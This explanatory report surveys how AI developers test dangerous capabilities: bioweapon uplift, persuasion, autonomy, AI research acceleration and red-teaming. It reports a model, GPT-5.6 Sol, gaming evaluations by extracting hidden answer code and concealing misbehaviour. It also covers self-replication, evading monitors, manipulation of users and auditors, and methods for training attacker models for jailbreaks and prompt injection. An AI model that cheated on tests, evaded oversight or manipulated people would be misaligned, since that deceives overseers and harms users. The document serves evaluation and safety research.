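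This is close to the CB-2 definition, in which a model makes up for missing specialists. But there were only five teams, the work was defensive and entirely on paper, and no team worked without the model. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but their opinions don't measure uplift.

Anthropic also has two automated tests for CB-2, developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. They measure how well a model can predict or design the function of a biological sequence. One compares the model with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

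*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. The human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts. The critique also suggests that Anthropic gave the model too few resources on the test with 57 people. The model could use a million tokens, worth $50, while the people had two to three hours, which the critique estimates gave them two to ten times as many resources. The wages it quotes, $150 to $250 an hour, imply an even larger gap because the people's time would cost $300 to $750, although the model also had a graphics processor. Anthropic could check this by raising the token limit and seeing whether the score improves.

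### Where Claude Opus 5.5 falls

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, mainly because its results on the company's chemical and biological tests differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

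This is a sensible way to assess a similar model quickly, but the conclusion can be no stronger than the one about Mythos 5.1. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card that also covers Mythos 5.1's predecessor, Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

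Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a gradual rise in ability. If each of five successive models is 10% better than its predecessor on some measure, every step looks modest, but the fifth is 61% better than the model that preceded the first. Anthropic can guard against this by comparing each new model with the same older one and by asking the same experts to rate both. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons, so findings from before and after that update may not be directly comparable.

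### Chemical weapons

Chemical risk receives much less testing than biological risk. The CB thresholds cover both, but all of Anthropic's automated CB tests for Mythos 5.1 were biological. Chemistry appeared only in the human red-teaming, where three experts rated the model's uplift. The earlier system card for Claude Opus 4 had the same imbalance, with little more than a page on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks combined and several pages on biology. The VCT and the novice trials described above are also about biology.

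One likely reason biology is tested more thoroughly than chemistry is the scale of the possible harm. Anthropic focuses on catastrophic consequences, and an infectious disease can spread far beyond where it is released, while a chemical harms only the people it reaches. Several companies also use ready-made biology tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). A developer that wanted to test chemistry as thoroughly would probably have to create much of the material itself.

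Neither reason is evidence that models give less help with chemistry. Two of the three chemistry experts judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on the uplift scale and higher than the biologists' median. The third gave it a 0. These ratings are too far apart for Anthropic to tell whether the model is a useful assistant in chemistry or a very poor one. Anthropic could start by asking more chemists to rate the same scenarios and building automated tests of harmless chemical troubleshooting to run on every checkpoint.

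## How is persuasion tested, and why do developers disagree about testing it before release?

Testers can measure persuasion more directly than a model's help with weapons, because they can safely let a model change someone's mind about a tax or a railway. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss the statement by text with a model or a human persuader, and then rate their agreement again. A randomly chosen control group has no persuasive conversation.

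The control group shows how much people's answers change without persuasion. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 62 among people who talked with the model, and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The model's effect is then 12 − 2 = 10 points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that measured persuasion this way, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version, in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India took part in tests of Gemini 3 Pro. The tests covered public policy, investments and food supplements, and participants could also act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

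Results from different studies are hard to compare because the control groups differ. Google's control group read cards that argued for one side. A model that persuaded people exactly as well as the cards would show no effect in Google's study, but it could show a large one in a study where the control group chatted about something unrelated.

These experiments need many participants because people's answers vary widely. If changes in people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, testers need about 250 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two models, and about 2,800 per model for a 1.5-point difference. At £12 an hour, the larger trial's 5,600 conversations of 14 minutes each would cost about £16,000 in participants' time, which is cheap compared with training a model. Developers could therefore run a trial on a few important checkpoints,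 though probably not on every one.

### Automated substitutes

One substitute is to use a model to look for manipulation in conversations. Google DeepMind defines manipulation as the harmful kind of persuasion, which bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason. Akbulut and colleagues used a model to check Gemini's replies for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. They checked the model's judgments against human annotations.

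The judge found these techniques in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal and told not to deceive. Yet the two versions often did equally well at changing participants' beliefs, so counting manipulative techniques shows how a model behaves but is a poor way to predict whether it will succeed. Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other people. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

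Another substitute is to have a model play the person being persuaded. When Akbulut and colleagues generated conversations this way, the judge found manipulative techniques more often than in conversations with real people. The researchers think this happened because simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. A developer that relied on simulated participants could therefore misjudge even how often its model uses manipulative techniques with real people.

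Predictions of persuasion work better when they are based on how real people's opinions changed. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. They then had it choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Choosing replies this way made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average, so the predictions were better than chance. The gain for the leading companies' models was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

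A simpler method is to count the factual claims in a conversation. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions in the 2025 experiments, and 75% among models post-trained by the companies that developed them. Software can count claims almost as well as human fact-checkers, so counting is a promising quick test for checkpoints. But the counts came from conversations with real people, and a simulated partner might draw out a different number. The method may also be worse at predicting what people do, because the same research group has found that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to take political action.

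### Size, post-training and prompting

In the 2025 experiments, a model trained with ten times as much computation was 1.6 points more persuasive on average. The relationship was clearest among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, where the gain was 1.8 points. The researchers found no reliable relationship among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

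Post-training could make a larger difference than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation, a developer would need more than a hundred times as much to get the same gain from size alone. Using the prediction model to choose replies raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

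Models were also more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Giving a model personal information about the participant never added more than one point. The most persuasive methods also tended to make models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy may be a side effect of making more claims, because telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

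An early checkpoint is a poor guide to how persuasive the finished model will be. Evaluators can make pre-training checkpoints comparable by lightly tuning each one for conversation in the same way, but this leaves out the later post-training that could matter most. Differences between checkpoints would also be hard to detect. If a tenfold increase in computation adds 1.6 points, a doubling adds about 0.5, and testers would need roughly 27,000 people per checkpoint to detect so small a change.

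It makes more sense to test persuasion late in post-training, and again after any major update, even if the update doesn't make the model larger. Testers should use the most persuasive instructions they know and choose the best of several replies, since an attacker could do both.

### Models against expert persuaders

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with people who had strong reasons to do well. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The study covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking with a human or an AI. The table gives average effects, in points, compared with an ordinary chat on a non-political topic.

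| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | The tournament itself | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI and studying its replies | 9.7 | 4.1 |

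The models' advantage seems to come mostly from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. The rules may have added to the models' advantage, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

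In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. People who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Claude's effect was about three times as large, but the ratio is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

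Most of the effect on people's opinions did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a follow-up to the donation experiment about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

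### OpenAI's case for monitoring

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first set of capability thresholds in 2023, but removed it in April 2025. Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a danger only if there is a plausible path to severe harm, tests can measure the ability behind it, AI makes it possible in a new way, and the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without saying which it failed. It argued that many of the risks needed systemic or societal solutions, and said it would deal with them through its ban on using its products for political campaigns, investigations of misuse, and work on ways to show where digital content comes from.

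The experiments partly support this decision. Researchers can measure a change of opinion fairly precisely, but neither of the Hackenburg studies shows how such a change would lead to harm on that scale. The effects also fade, which counts against calling the harm impossible to remedy. But a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election doesn't need a lasting effect, and a victim may never recover money sent to a fraudster. The danger is also hard to dismiss as an old one, because a model can outperform expert persuaders and hold many conversations at once.

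In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. The framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI has defined three levels of capability each for cyber attacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand. The early state of the research can't fully explain the missing levels, because OpenAI defined levels for loss of control even though it describes most of them as exploratory too.

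The best argument for monitoring is that the harm depends heavily on how people use a model. Someone running an influence campaign has to reach people and keep them talking, and a laboratory experiment with paid participants can't measure how often that happens. Monitoring can also detect many accounts working together. The experiment with shorter, slower replies suggests that limits on a product could reduce a model's persuasiveness without changing the model. Testing one company's model before release would also do little to stop someone from making a small open model more persuasive.

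Monitoring also has weaknesses. It can reveal that someone is running a campaign, but without a control group it can't easily show whether the campaign is changing anyone's mind. A company that releases a model's weights can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers. Monitoring after release also comes too late if a model has already persuaded its developer's staff to trust it during internal use. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a model with harmful aims could influence the people auditing it.

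### Google DeepMind's case for testing

In September 2025, Google DeepMind introduced a harmful manipulation threshold for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company told Axios that it had developed new tests, some with human participants. Akbulut and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour is what testers can reliably observe before release. They also consider manipulation harmful even when it fails, because it undermines a person's ability to reason. Developers can therefore look for this harm without waiting for a manipulation campaign to succeed.

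Google's results show how hard it is to set a threshold. Gemini was most effective at changing people's beliefs and behaviour on investments and least effective on health. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A model could therefore appear safe in one test and be much more persuasive on another topic or in another country. Researchers also can't ethically cause participants serious harm, so they infer the danger in high-stakes situations from experiments with small bonuses and fictional products. The definition Axios quoted doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial.

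Google DeepMind (2026) also calls its threshold "exploratory", so the two companies are closer than their policies first suggest. In practice, though, Google has a threshold that its tests can help it assess, while OpenAI has no level at which a result would require it to act. A reasonable starting point for such a level would be the performance of expert human persuaders under the same conditions. If a model exceeded it, a developer could test the model on more topics and prepare limits on its use, though the result would not prove that the model was dangerous.

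The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so signatories must assess it before release. OpenAI uses its governance framework as the public summary of how it meets the Code, so it can't leave the whole assessment until after release. It may not need a new experiment for this, because its general process also draws on published research, expert advice and experience with earlier models. But evidence from an earlier model can be misleading, as the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o shows. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial with about 500 people per version would have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-point difference.

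## How is the ability to act without human direction tested?

In April 2025, OpenAI divided its single "Model Autonomy" risk category into three, partly because the abilities need different tests. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is its ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep operating. AI self-improvement is its ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model more capable.

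A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might write software for hours but be unable to rent a server, or greatly speed up its developer's research while people still choose every experiment. OpenAI set capability thresholds only for self-improvement. It thought the threat models for the other two abilities were not mature enough, so it made them "research categories", which it studies without committing to a threshold.

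### How a time horizon works

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of the first ability. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model is expected to complete with a 50% success rate. METR found that the time people need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Models seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

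METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The model attempts each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

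P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. When t equals h, the chance is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

If h is two hours and b is 0.8, the model has a 75% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 25% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/b), or 21 minutes. Its 99% horizon is only 23 seconds, which helps explain why METR doesn't report horizons at that level. To measure one, METR would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

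A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish faster. A model's chance of success can also be far from even on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the project, so someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

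Developers can run most of this test automatically on a checkpoint. In theory the runs take about a day, but faults and manual checks usually stretch the work to a week or two. If the horizons of frontier models double every four months, they grow by about 8% in two weeks, which is much less than the uncertainty in a single measurement.

### Why long horizons are uncertain

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

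The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the curve has to extend beyond the data, and a few results can shift it a lot. With b fixed at 0.8, a model that solves six out of ten eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 13 hours, while one that solves eight has a horizon of 45 hours.

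The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because multiplying all the human times by the same number changes every model's horizon by the same factor. An error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

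Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also reflect unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer that sets an alarm level in hours needs to know where its model falls on this scale.

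METR published an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should help with the 16-hour limit, but human times will remain uncertain because few people will spend weeks on a test task.

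### How cheating changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
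|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

In a simplified example, a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks, completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluators discard the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. On the curve with b = 0.8, those rates correspond to horizons of about 5, 11 and 23 hours. The differences for Sol were larger because discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

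None of the three methods is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had existed. Discarding the runs with cheating probably overstates it, since models may cheat most on tasks they can't otherwise do. Counting cheating as success measures a different skill, exploiting faults in a test. A better solution is to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

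METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. The time-horizon test alone could not have settled the question, because the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

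### Acquiring resources and self-replication

A long time horizon doesn't show that a model could keep itself running if its developer tried to shut it down. A realistic test of that ability would be dangerous if the model succeeded, so evaluators test the component skills in controlled environments. RepliBench, a set of such tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a computer system, starting copies elsewhere, and keeping them running. The models available in early 2025 could do many of the individual tasks but had trouble passing the identity checks that some providers require and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

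Testing each step separately shows which one is holding a model back, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model could complete them all. If a model had an independent 80% chance of success in each of the four areas, it would complete all four only 41% of the time. The real chance could be lower if the steps are harder to combine than to do separately. It could also be higher, because a model that gets several attempts may need to succeed only once, and a human accomplice could do a step that the model can't. Models have improved greatly at long tasks since early 2025, so those results are no longer good evidence about current models.

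### Engineering tasks and research judgement

Automated tests of AI research mostly measure engineering, because software can check whether a program runs or a model trains faster. They work well for ruling out the ability to automate research, which requires engineering, but a model that passes may still choose unimportant questions or misread its results.

METR's November update gives some evidence of this gap. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, so models improve faster at coding than at tasks that depend on judgement.

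OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models efficiently. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

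These rates are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what models can do in real work, because benchmark tasks are unusually clean and have clear measures of success. The figures support him on the length of the horizon. If 2.8 hours is typical of the two-to-four-hour tasks and b is again 0.8, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours in October, while METR had already estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Part of the gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who already knows it, so the same task could count as longer at METR.

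Naam also argues from OpenAI's June to October results at 80% reliability that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecasters predicted. By the same rough calculation, however, the 50% horizon was just under 40 minutes in March, so it doubled about every four months, close to METR's trend. The March figure is uncertain because it lies below the range of task lengths. But a developer should not assume that real-world ability is growing slowly just because it started from a lower level.

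### Measuring a twofold acceleration

Another approach is to measure how much a model speeds up research. OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement partly do this. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

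Anthropic's criterion has two conditions, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of whether Anthropic meets this criterion.

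For that investigation, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

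Including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it much harder to argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone who saw only the public models could make that argument.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on how one reads the criterion. METR compared recent progress with a period when growth may have been unusually slow, while Anthropic's criterion uses the fastest earlier rate. If that rate was 20% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration on the index falls from 1.9 to 1.6. The second condition could require AI to be only the main cause of the acceleration, or to account for the whole doubling. If the acceleration is 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raised the rate to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9,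 or about 1.7 times the old one, which may be enough unless AI has to account for the whole doubling.

Opinions therefore differ on whether Anthropic's models have reached the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe they had, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra believes that it already has. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions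 and promised a report on where the company stands. Outsiders can't settle the question themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Cotra also calculates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Suppose computing power and better algorithms each contribute half of the original progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. The rate of discovery is then proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling that rate would take nine times as much labour. Because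 new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, she settles on roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered them with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Cotra's result also depends heavily on her assumptions. If AI had only doubled the rate of algorithmic discovery, the same calculation would imply only four times the labour. The agreement between the two figures therefore only modestly supports either one.

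The main drawback of measuring acceleration is that the results come late. A developer can run an engineering test on a checkpoint within days, but researchers may have to use a model for months before anyone can tell how much faster they are working. By then the company has already deployed the model internally. Anthropic's criterion allows for this by including acceleration the company expects, and OpenAI calls its fivefold measure a "lagging indicator". To act in time, a developer has to forecast acceleration from quicker tests, and it can use measurements like METR's to check how well those tests predict it.

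### From autonomy to loss of control

OpenAI's 2026 governance framework reunites parts of the old autonomy category under loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It defines three tiers. A Tier 1 model can reliably complete complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives people only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily. A Tier 2 model is broadly equivalent to an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can evade control in ways that monitoring doesn't reliably detect. OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 include acquiring resources against active countermeasures, so self-replication falls under this tier, though it still has no threshold of its own.

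Each tier combines the ability to work alone with the ability to avoid detection, and it is unclear from the descriptions which tier a model belongs in if it is much better at one than the other. The tiers are also hard to test, because evaluators can only count the evasion they detect. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour obviously enough for OpenAI's monitoring to catch it. If a future model did this much less, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to hide it.

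## What do automated tests find that human testers miss, and what do humans find that automation misses?

Developers combine automated tests with human judgement for all four risks. Software can repeat a search thousands of times, while people can notice a problem that nobody told them to look for. The table separates fixed tests, which give every checkpoint the same tasks, from automated red-teaming, in which a model invents new tasks.

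| | Fixed automated tests | Automated red-teaming | Human red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Many examples of known failures | Many attempts, often with few strategies | Few attempts, but of very different kinds |
| Repeatability | High | Moderate, because each run may take a different path | Low, because testers differ and learn as they go |
| Cost per checkpoint | Low once the test exists | Computing time and grading | High, because experts must start again each time |
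| Novelty of findings | Low | Mostly variations, plus some inputs no person would write | High with skilled testers |
| Realism | Limited to situations the designers foresaw | Simulated users may not behave like real ones | High if testers have an attacker's skills and time |
| Judgement of severity | A fixed scoring rule | A grader model, whose mistakes can steer the search | Experts can weigh the consequences, but they disagree |

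Automated testing can cost far less than human testing. *CoFiBreak* (2026), which trains a model to attack other models over several turns of conversation, reports fees of about $24 per training run for judging strategies and calculating rewards, not counting the researchers' own computers. The five biologists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 spent a total of 80 hours on it. At an assumed $200 an hour, their time would cost $16,000, not counting pay for the language-model specialists and the graders.

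Most direct comparisons of automated and human testing are about safeguards, because researchers can easily count how often an attack gets past a refusal. These comparisons provide much less evidence about which approach is better at finding dangerous abilities.

### How one model attacks another

Two studies from 2022 established the main approaches. At Anthropic, Deep Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers attack language models of several sizes and published 38,961 of the attacks. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types did not. At DeepMind, Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another and used a classifier to check the replies. This uncovered tens of thousands of offensive answers. They also trained the questioning model with reinforcement learning. According to the paper *DiveR-CT* (2024),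 this made the questions less varied, until the model's choices were almost predictable.

Automated red-teaming still follows a basic loop in which a proposer model writes an input, the tested model responds, and a grader scores the response. The proposer then adapts, either by reading the scores of earlier attempts or through training that changes its weights.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, shows why the loop tends to produce variants of one failure. The proposer wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. An attack earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and training strengthened or weakened it according to its advantage:

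advantage = (reward − average reward for the 16 attacks) / standard deviation of those rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, three using one strategy and the fourth using another. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training strengthens the common strategy three times and the rare one once. The rare strategy gets no extra reward, even if it has exposed a more serious weakness. The next batch will probably contain more attacks of the common kind, which will then earn an even larger share of the rewards.

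Tava measured variety by the average distance between numerical representations of attacks on the same request. After 24 rounds of training the proposer, variety had fallen to 61–63% of its starting level in all three runs, while success against the original version of the tested model had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs variety rose at first, so a check after the first few updates would have missed the later fall. The experiment used small open models and only 26 test requests, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results. Even so, the pattern matches what happened in 2022.

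A developer that tracked only the success rate would conclude that its red-teaming was improving. If it then trained the model to resist these attacks, the training would cover only a narrow range of failures.

### Rewarding variety

A proposer rewarded for attacks that differ from its earlier ones can earn that reward by rewording old attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026) found this in tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working. The proposers varied their wording around a few strategies, and their estimated coverage of unfamiliar attacks stopped improving during training. *PIPETTE* therefore describes a reward for strategies missing from a record, updated during training, of those already found. The method scales this reward separately from the reward for success so that neither makes the other negligible.

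*CoFiBreak* also rewards a wider range of strategies. Its proposer found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful strategies as the best competing method. Within ten attempts, it succeeded on 98.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. But it classifies strategies with a list that stays fixed during training, so it can't identify a new kind of attack until someone notices it and adds it to the list.

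Rewarding variety can also make training less reliable. In one experiment in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), this reward slightly lowered success on familiar types of request and raised it on unfamiliar ones. With other settings, including those that had worked best without the reward, training collapsed and the proposer almost always failed. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another approach, which takes ideas from a method that produces varied but mostly unsuccessful attacks and then uses reinforcement learning to make them effective.

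### What direct comparisons show

The largest comparison, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), favours automation. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to break through the protections in 30 online challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried this way, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. All the researchers work at Dreadnode, the company that built the challenge platform.

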